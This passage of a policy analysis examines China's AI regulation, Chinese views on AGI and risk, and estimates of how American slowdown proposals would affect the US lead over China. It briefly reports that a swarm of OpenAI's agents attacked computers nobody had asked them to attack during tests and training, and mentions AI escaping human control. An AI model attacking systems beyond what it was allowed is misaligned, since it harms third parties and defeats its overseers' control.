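| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment of 21.3% in mid-2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
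| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Labelling rules and closer supervision, but also a drive to spread AI through the economy |

This account fits the softening of the 2023 draft well, but it is harder to use for prediction. Confidence and economic growth rose and fell together in the second and third periods, and four periods are too few to show which matters more.

China's response to an American slowdown would depend partly on whether confidence in its AI or the weakness of its economy has more influence on regulation. A slowdown would make Chinese models look stronger next to American ones, but it would not make China's economy healthier. If confidence matters more, Beijing might tighten its rules and slow its own companies. If the economy matters more, it would have good reason to keep the rules loose and let companies take advantage of the slowdown. Policy since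 early 2025 fits both explanations. Regulators have added rules and stepped up enforcement, but they also approved nearly twice as many generative AI services in 2025 as in 2024.

### The general AI law

China has so far not passed a general AI law like the European Union's. The State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft as in preparation in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, then dropped it from the 2025 plan, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan noted in a commentary quoted by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Zhang had earlier titled an analysis of the softened 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in party circles.

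Official statements in 2026 differed on how quickly China should pursue an AI law. In March the legislature's annual report promised only further research on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang (2026), in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*. In May the State Council said it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, but National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 bills the council planned to submit that year. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that a vice minister of justice also called such legislation a priority. In July the planning agency called for faster progress on an AI law.

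No such law was among those that legislators adopted on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). They did pass a revised Water Law, one of the 14 bills on the State Council's list. Legislators had already added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, and the revised version took effect in January 2026.

The delay is consistent with the government's preference for narrow rules that it can change quickly. It also means China has not used the most obvious way to impose limits on training, if its leaders ever want them.

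### Whether regulation slowed Chinese developers

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new models 30 days before release. Two weeks earlier he had cancelled the signing of a version that allowed 90 days, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Sheehan replied that China's experience contradicted this reasoning. When China's generative AI rules took effect in 2023, Chinese models were far behind American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. Instead, they largely caught up, under rules much heavier than anything in Trump's order.

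Sheehan thinks policy matters much less than money, talent and computing power, and he does not claim that regulation helped China catch up. He also credits the way China regulates, which officials sum up as "small, fast, flexible". Each regulation addresses a particular problem and reuses tools from earlier ones, as the 2023 measures reused the algorithm filing system. Many details go into technical standards, which companies help write and regulators can revise. Officials who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with companies, and enforcement became more reasonable.

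"Largely caught up" somewhat overstates the case, since most measurements still put Chinese models several months behind. But the gap did narrow after the rules took effect, which suggests that they did not cripple Chinese companies. The rules may still have slowed those companies. Nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have advanced without the rules, and distillation and published American research helped them over the same years. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, and that period included the first months of the filing system, so companies may have spent some of it waiting for approval.

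Some people argue both that strict rules hold Chinese companies back and that a country can regulate AI without losing its lead. Evidence for either claim weakens the other, and the record since 2023 better supports the second. American politicians therefore have less reason to fear testing requirements and less reason to count on Chinese regulation to protect the American lead.

The two claims are easier to reconcile given where the rules apply. Zou and Zhang describe the 2023 measures as aimed at services open to the public, particularly the safety of their content. Complying takes staff, money and time, including some work during training to filter data. But a company waiting for approval can keep using its chips to train the next model, so the effect is much like that of a release delay.

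Rules on public AI services could eventually slow the training of new models by leaving companies with less money for computing power, though no one has measured by how much. When the rules delay a launch, a company loses revenue and user feedback, which matters more to a start-up than to Alibaba. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment names regulatory scrutiny as one cause, along with slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty.

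China's rules also have a different purpose from those that safety advocates want in the United States. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared them with California's AI law in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Chinese rules focus on information and data protection, while California's law requires companies to plan for an AI system escaping human control or killing large numbers of people. A model that passes the Chinese test on political questions could still be dangerous in ways the test does not cover.

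China's rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI do not cap computing power or model capabilities, so they offer no example of a country that limited training and kept its position in AI.

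## What Chinese officials and developers say about risk and AGI

China's AI rules don't limit the size of the models companies can train, so any restraint in training would depend on what its leaders and developers want. People who expect restraint often say that Chinese leaders are too wary of unreliable systems to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. That claim mixes three separate ideas, and each implies a different response to an American slowdown.

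Chinese leaders may fear that AI will weaken the Communist Party's political control, which would lead them to censor chatbots but not to stop training. If they fear accidents, including an AI system escaping human control, they would limit dangerous experiments at home and might match an American slowdown or sign a treaty. If they doubt that AGI is near, they would keep spending on ordinary uses of AI whatever the United States did, until something changed their minds.

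A leader who thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to worry now about losing control of it. Evidence that Chinese leaders doubt AGI is near therefore makes it less likely that they have this worry, which is the one motive that would lead China to stop.

### What officials have warned about

China's security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political system, institutions and official ideology, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). His warning came a day after Dario Amodei published his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown. Chen also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. A minister who sees foreign AI as a threat to the regime has a reason to want stronger Chinese AI, so his warning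 is poor evidence that China would stop training.

China's two most senior leaders have talked about controlling AI itself. In July, President Xi Jinping asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In November, Premier Li Qiang urged other countries to keep humans in control of intelligent machines (The Standard, *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs*, 2026). At a summit with President Trump on 19 November, Xi said their countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control at all times (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

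In public, Xi was more open to joint limits than Trump was. But Xi committed China to nothing specific, and "human control" can mean several things. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That agreement would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries, which would make the agreement hard to keep.

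China has also taken institutional steps. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, listed several in The Wire China in September 2025. A 2024 party resolution, which Xi helped draft, proposed an "AI security oversight system". In February 2025 leading Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It published a framework for international cooperation against "substantial AI risks". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a strong appetite for cooperation in these steps.

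It is hard to tell which danger such texts refer to, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm. A translator's note explains this double meaning in the English version of the AI Plus initiative, the State Council's (2025) policy for spreading AI through the economy. An "AI security oversight system" could therefore be meant to catch malfunctioning models, hostile foreigners or forbidden opinions.

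The AI Plus text is more specific. It lists models whose workings nobody can inspect, false answers and biased algorithms as risks, all ordinary reliability problems. It calls for monitoring, warning and emergency response systems, which would also help in a serious accident. But it also sets a target for the spread of new smart devices and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Their penetration is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Phones and cars may account for much of that total, but a government that greatly feared autonomous systems would be unlikely to set a target for spreading them.

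### An ambiguous term

Chinese officials use one phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), for both "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI". Translators have to choose between the two, and choosing the first can make a policy on software with many uses read like a plan to build a machine as capable as a person.

The dispute over whether China is pursuing AGI goes back to the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the fullest statement of the view that it is, quotes one of the plan's research goals, which contains the term, as an early sign of this ambition. The article later says that policy in those years stopped short of using the term, although the goal it quotes includes it.

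The Politburo, the party's top leadership, used the term AGI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* reports that a couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily referred to the meeting and explained the term by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do multiple tasks. Officials often use such articles to interpret brief announcements. ChinaTalk also reports that the industry ministry then listed the term as a funding priority, next to the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that aimed at data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

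The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, is harder to explain this way. In it, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and to "explore development paths" for *tongyong* AI. The next sentence is about "general-purpose large models", which are today's chatbots and similar systems. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan treats these as two separate tracks, so *tongyong* AI can no longer safely be read as general-purpose AI.

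The history of the wording supports Qian. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths" to *tongyong* AI through robots and brain-inspired systems, in almost the same Chinese words as the national plan. The plan's sentence about large models closely resembles a June 2025 instruction from the industry ministry. The Jamestown Foundation quotes both texts. The planners therefore seem to have combined two older policies, one on research into new kinds of AI and one on using the kind that already exists.

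That makes AGI the more likely meaning, but it does not show how much the government cares about it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* takes the cautious verb "explore" as a sign that Beijing is either unconvinced that making current models larger is the only route or unwilling to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. The LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. One commenter replied that five-year plans matter more than the 2017 document because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on them. That is a fair point about numerical targets, but it would be hard to judge a governor against a goal as vague as "explore".

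The AI Plus initiative never uses the term "AGI", but it supports several things that an AGI effort would need, including new model designs, the technology for very large computing clusters, and "multi-path" research that does not depend on one approach. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that the State Council had in effect made applied AGI a benchmark of modernisation. This overstates the text, since its target for smart devices and agents measures how widely people use AI, not how intelligent it is. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate went too far the other way in joking that AI Plus meant adding AI to "literally anything but AGI". Qian reports that state-backed laboratories interpret the initiative creatively to justify research on AGI. About seven months after leaving AGI out of AI Plus, the government included it in the Five-Year Plan.

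### What developers want

The heads of Chinese AI companies have been much more open about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said his company's research concerned superintelligence, and Moonshot's chief executive called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in early 2025 that AGI was the company's ultimate goal. He defined it as AI able to do more than 80 per cent of what people can. His reason for pursuing it was commercial. He said wages make up half of the world's output, so AGI would create the largest industry of all. By that September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

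Some of this is marketing. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his vision of AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose joke is that it is "all about bubbles". Qian suggests asking what people mean by AGI, and whom they mean by China, before asking how seriously China takes it. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Liang and Wu are exceptions among Chinese developers, most of whom compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into machines.

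Many Chinese scientists who want AGI imagine a different route to it from the one American laboratories favour. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to reach it through recursive self-improvement in software. Zhang Peng describes a longer loop, in which a model acts in the physical world through a robot, observes the result and learns from it. Robots learn more slowly than software, so progress by this route would probably take longer. Qian expects that even if Beijing did decide to race, it would not rush to build the system American laboratories have in mind.

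Chinese laboratories are doing some of the same work as American ones to automate AI development, but they describe it in different terms. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published work on a system that is trained on its own experience of using tools. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Both figures come from the developers themselves, and neither developer described its work as recursive self-improvement. Automating programming is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI, so an analyst who searches only for the American terms will miss such work.

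The absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project is little evidence about whether Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, because private companies can do so without a state project, as the leading American laboratories do. Graylin, who worked in the Chinese technology industry for decades, says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If that is right, Chinese leaders' caution had little effect on how one of the country's most important laboratories reached the frontier. Graylin adds that the state can still direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. Chinese leaders could therefore probably stop a private attempt to build AGI if they noticed it and wanted to stop it.

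A lack of money has limited these ambitions more than caution has. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend about $52 billion on computing over three years, or $17.5 billion a year. Amazon alone had spent almost $78 billion in 2024. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, drug-making and new materials as well as models. ChinaTalk compares it with the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, intended to spend.

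### Whether China is racing

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a debate between two invented characters, one who believes China is racing to AGI and one who doubts it. It judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially about the government. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central push to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reached the same view that September. They wrote that most influential policy advisers in China saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there, and that it was unclear whether the top leaders wanted AGI. In their account, the race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

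The Jamestown Foundation thinks this misses how Chinese planning works. It argues that frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy support each other, with everyday uses bringing growth and legitimacy and research securing technology that foreigners cannot withhold. It cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with municipal and national backing, and AGI programmes in Shanghai, Anhui and elsewhere. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* likewise describes local AGI initiatives in Wuhan. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. A professor who briefed the same session sees AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world.

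The two sides disagree more about what counts as racing than about the facts. The foundation shows that parts of the Chinese state fund research on AGI, and the sceptics can accept this. It does not show that Chinese leaders expect AGI within a few years or would give up other goals to build it first. China would rush to build AGI during a US slowdown only if its leaders held those views. Many of the local programmes, when examined in detail, are also about healthcare, city management and self-driving cars.

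ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and changed their tone in public. The tone has changed somewhat. In 2025 ChinaTalk described AI as one priority among many, but in early 2026 Arcesati wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees it as unlike any other general-purpose technology. The Five-Year Plan followed within weeks. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested but does not believe AGI is about to transform the world.

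China shows less sign of centralising its resources. By one estimate it added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small data centres that often stood partly idle. ChinaTalk's sceptic saw this as a lack of belief in AGI. The believer answered that companies would build huge clusters if American export controls let them buy the best chips. Both explanations fit, which makes the absence of a giant cluster weaker evidence about China's intentions. In AI Plus, the State Council wants closer national coordination of computing power to make it cheap and available to everyone. A government preparing a crash programme would be more likely to reserve its chips for one or two laboratories.

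The Jamestown Foundation did not say what would change its view, but it predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents in the short run, and new national programmes built around large models later. The sentence on AGI in the Five-Year Plan sets no capability target, which counts slightly against the foundation's view.

Another possible sign is how the government treats finished models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the heads of Chinese laboratories felt no official pressure to stop publishing their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Such limits would suggest that leaders had begun to see frontier models as strategic assets, though a government might also impose them out of fear of misuse.

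### Public opinion

Chinese leaders face little visible public pressure to slow down. An essay in Asterisk cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents but less than 45 per cent of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. In a 2025 report by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 88 per cent of Chinese respondents and 48 per cent of Americans said they deliberately used AI.

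Asterisk questions whether these answers show enthusiasm. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in state industry by the end of 1999, and the official message was that change was inevitable and people had to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the latest opportunity will be left behind for good. In 2026 thousands of people queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones. Someone who thinks AI will take their job unless they master it may well tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, and most surveys don't ask questions that would show whether the answer reflects fear or hope.

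The two readings lead to much the same prediction about how China would respond to a slowdown. Hopeful and frightened users alike are unlikely to demand a pause while they think falling behind is the greater danger. Chinese leaders have taught that falling behind is dangerous for the country as a whole, too. Mao Zedong adapted Stalin's line that those who fall behind get beaten, and official accounts of China's defeats by foreign powers still often repeat it. This is a reason to doubt that Beijing would pass up a chance to overtake the United States out of caution alone.

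### Chinese reactions to the September proposals

When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the official Chinese response was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

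Beijing had grounds for calling Amodei's slowdown plan a Cold War script. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Chinese officials were responding to a plan that would slow American companies somewhat but restrict Chinese ones much more, so their anger is weak evidence of how they would answer an offer of equal limits on both countries.

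Experts quoted by Global Times a few days later went further, arguing that the executives who wanted to slow down and the politicians who refused a moratorium both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies ask for a slowdown when staying ahead gets harder. He predicted that "No company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted the others to stop while it continued. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought that talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not yet won them an overwhelming lead.

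These comments come from people who work on telecoms and trade, and a party newspaper chose to print them, so they are not a survey of Chinese opinion. But if Chinese officials share Ma's suspicion and think an American slowdown is a pretence, they have no reason to match it, however much they fear accidents. A release delay would be especially hard to trust, because American laboratories would go on developing better models out of sight. Outsiders would find it easier to confirm a halt in building data centres.

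Chinese writers have also asked for cooperation in general terms. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), published a month before Amodei's essay, called on the leading countries to turn competition into cooperation. A country that is behind and would like export controls lifted gives up little by making such appeals. They would be stronger evidence of restraint if they included an offer to limit something Chinese laboratories are doing now.

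### How an American slowdown could change Chinese intentions

Chinese leaders made almost all their statements about AGI while American companies were ahead and speeding up. Their views could change if the United States stopped, and some Chinese opinions have already changed quickly. Allen Zhu, a prominent investor, dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" in 2024, but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. In 2023, when Chinese regulators thought China was behind, they softened their draft rules on generative AI within three months.

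Qian suggests that companies short of chips have a strong incentive to favour a route to AGI that depends more on robots and factories than on computing power. If that is partly why Chinese scientists favour robots, a larger supply of chips could make the American route more attractive to them.

The reason for an American slowdown would also matter. Beijing would learn little from a new testing rule about how close AGI was. But if American companies halted training because their own systems had nearly escaped control, Chinese leaders would learn that such systems were both possible and dangerous. That would give leaders who already feared accidents more reason to stop, but those who had held back only because they doubted AGI was near would no longer have a reason not to race.

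Continuing at full speed carries a similar risk. If an American company built something close to AGI, Chinese leaders would probably stop doubting AGI then too, but they would be further behind. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that China's government did not seem to believe in AGI. He worried that if it came to believe late, it would find catching up harder and might take dangerous steps to do so.

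## Estimates of what a US slowdown would do to the lead

If American developers forgo a month of progress, the US lead could shrink by a month, by less, or not at all, depending on the kind of slowdown and how much of China's progress comes from new American work. The estimated loss from testing rules is a few days, while a pause of several years could eliminate the lead.

### Amodei's limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

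Amodei also says, in a passage Qian quotes, that companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because beyond that point "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). A lead of about seven months would allow a shorter delay than the year or two he wants.

He therefore proposed restrictions on China too, and expected them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Anthropic had earlier said that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would roughly cover the delay he has in mind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both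 are possible if the restrictions slow China more than pacing slows the United States. But how long the United States could delay without losing its lead would then depend on controls that Washington has repeatedly loosened and tightened.

It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down, and none had a clear answer. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", but a government that took this literally would never accept a slowdown that reduced it. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make it hard to know when a slowdown had reduced the lead to the minimum a government had chosen.

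Amodei's limit is correct only if Chinese developers would advance at the same speed whatever American developers did. Some of his opponents make the same assumption. David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". At the other extreme, the newsletter mtslive's *America First* suggests that Chinese progress may follow American progress so closely that the United States could slow the global frontier on its own, without a treaty.

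A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let L be the American lead in months, S the months of progress that American developers forgo, and d the share of Chinese progress over that time that depends on new American work. The lead that remains is

L − (1 − d) × S

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a lead of seven months and a slowdown that costs American developers six months of progress.

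| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American work | Progress China loses | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (Amodei's assumption) | 0 months | 1 month |
| Half | 3 months | 4 months |
| All | 6 months | 7 months |

If half of Chinese progress depends on new American work, American developers could give up 14 months of progress before China caught up, twice what Amodei's limit allows.

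No one has measured how much of each new foreign model comes from the public abilities of American ones. mtslive calls its own argument speculation and asks for someone to measure this. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation halves China's lag, but that figure applies when both countries keep advancing, so it can't be used to work out how fast Chinese laboratories would advance if American ones stopped.

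### What a follower can still copy

The main objection to this calculation is that Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models and papers after American developers slowed down. Their own progress could then slow only when most of the American lead was gone.

Suppose that American developers stop completely with a seven-month lead, and that Chinese developers would advance at half speed without new American work. If the Chinese developers slowed down at once, they would take 14 months to catch up. If they kept their full speed until they were two months behind, they would catch up after nine months, taking five months to close the first five months of the gap and four to close the last two. Amodei's assumption gives seven months, so in this second case dependence on American work delays China by only two months.

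Some existing American work would stay more useful to China than the rest. Published ideas would remain available, and training data would keep getting cheaper for a while after American companies stopped buying new sets. But distillation needs continuing access to a model, which American companies could restrict during a slowdown. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model in early 2026 also suggests that answers from older models were less useful to it. These are reasons to expect Chinese progress to slow somewhat early on, but probably not to drop to half speed on the first day.

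Catching up is also easier than moving ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei understates the American lead, especially if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier much further. A Chinese lab that had caught up would have to find new methods through its own experiments, with fewer chips. This matters much more to someone who fears Chinese dominance than to someone who fears a race between two equal powers.

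China could also speed up in response. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The preprint models a race between two countries whose choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to take advantage. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. This result is about what the follower would want to do, and a chip shortage could still prevent China from sprinting very fast.

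### Disclosure and testing rules

These objections matter little for rules that hardly slow AI companies. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the main American AI safety bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bills require the largest companies to disclose safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

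Alexander estimated that two non-profits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a large company would spend $25 million to do the same. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him the figure was perhaps ten times higher, or 1 per cent, because of complexity, staff and delay. He expected safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and checks on where chips are, which might add another 1 per cent.

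An American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times bigger. The Institute for Progress equates each doubling of compute with 3.25 months, so the US lead would shrink by about three days.

Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten about the cost of a rule and there were ten such rules. One rule that added ten per cent to training costs would shorten the lead by about two weeks. Ten would double training costs and shorten the lead by 3.25 months, about half its measured length. His conclusion therefore holds if he is wrong by that much about one rule, but not if he is that wrong about many.

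The estimate applies less well to waiting periods. A rule that gave the government 90 days to test each model would add little to the cost of training but would keep the model from customers for three months, which makes it more like a release delay.

Rules on how people use AI could also do more damage than their effect on training costs suggests. Alexander cites a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and other institutions to assess every year whether the AI they use for decisions discriminates. He fears that such requirements would discourage small organisations from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete hardest in practical applications.

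Safety rules might even increase the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a system for locating chips would help stop smuggling. Alexander doesn't estimate the size of these benefits, but they wouldn't have to be large. If a theft would wipe out a lead of six and a half months, a rule that delayed US companies by three days would make up for that delay by cutting the chance of the theft by about 1.5 percentage points.

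### Limits on computing power

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed a law with five elements. Three of them (risk assessments, testing, and outside evaluators inside companies) are similar to the rules whose cost Alexander estimated. The other two, pacing itself and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, can work only by slowing development.

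ChinaTalk has published the most direct analysis of how limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in AI research, would affect the US lead. It combines the Institute for Progress' estimates with proposals for pacing AI development from the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought. It concludes that these limits would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. By the institute's estimates, a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect.

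The table applies the conversion to cuts of different sizes, starting from the leading American laboratories' 16-to-one advantage. The last column subtracts the 6.5 months that distillation is supposed to give China.

| American compute that remains | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
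| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | none |

Halving American compute eliminates half the measured lead, and cutting it by three-quarters eliminates all of it. The second result is probably too pessimistic, because distillation would help Chinese laboratories less as they caught up and had less to learn. ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the lead to account for unreleased models. Even so, the table suggests that ChinaTalk's conclusion holds comfortably if compute is cut by half, but only doubtfully if it is cut by three-quarters.

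The conversion may fail for large cuts. It is based on a period when laboratories' compute was growing, and no leading laboratory has given up three-quarters of its compute and continued its research. A company facing a modest cut could drop its least promising experiments, so the first cuts might delay it by less than 3.25 months. Deeper cuts would affect the experiments that produce new methods. Some new models might also need more compute than the cap allowed, however efficiently a company worked.

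Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, converts compute into research speed instead of months of lead. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He thinks research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, because researchers cannot divide their work perfectly among more machines. The American laboratory would therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models.

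On those numbers, an American company that gave up half its research compute would still work about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese rival. It would lose its speed advantage only after giving up more than 70 per cent. But halving its compute would slow its own progress by about 30 per cent, or about three and a half months every year. Under the Institute for Progress' conversion, the loss from a halving stays at 3.25 months however long the slowdown lasts, so the two methods give similar results for a one-year slowdown but different results for a longer one.

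Their estimates of compute also differ. Parrack's 3.5 to one compares one company with another, while the 16 to one appears to compare the leading laboratories of each country as groups. The Institute for Progress' conversion turns a ratio of 3.5 to one into a lead of just under six months. That is only slightly less than the measured gap, so there would be little difference for distillation to explain. Halving American compute would then leave a lead of less than three months.

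Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States can slow down, because he considers its national advantage in compute, which he puts at nine to one, more important than a few months' lead in models. He would limit only the compute that companies use for research and let them keep running models for customers. If China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else.

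One objection he considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. An American company with a fifth of US compute would have only 1.8 times as much as a single project using all of China's. American companies could respond by coordinating, but Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Release delays

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about release delays. It expects the gap between the best models inside each country's laboratories, released or not, to stay about the same or perhaps widen. If following American work saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delay releases by an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

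The published gap could shrink at the same time. Suppose the lead is again seven months, and American laboratories begin to hold every model for six months before releasing it. If Chinese developers keep their speed, the real gap stays at seven months but the published gap falls to one. If they lose three months of progress because they have no new models to study, the real gap grows to ten months and the published gap is four. This change happens only once, because after six months American companies start releasing models again, each six months later than they otherwise would have.

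A delay at Z.ai in late 2026 supports the view that losing access to new American work slows a Chinese laboratory. Z.ai had planned to release its next main model, GLM-5.5, in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that safeguards against distillation had partly held it up, and that new limits on renting American chips could push it into 2027. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model. This evidence is limited, because it is one person's account of one company and the safeguards were only part of the cause.

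Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that action against distillation would mainly slow the updates Chinese laboratories release between major models, because these rely on post-training. He expected limits on rented compute to do more to slow the large pre-training runs behind the major models. If so, an American release delay would deprive Chinese laboratories of some updates but would do less to stop them from training a new generation.

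A release delay reduces the US lead only slightly because it hardly slows development. It gives outsiders more time to test a model and companies more time to fix it. It does not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants before models reach critical capability levels, because laboratories would keep building and using stronger models internally. It also would not have prevented the summer's incidents, which OpenAI's agents caused during the company's own tests and training.

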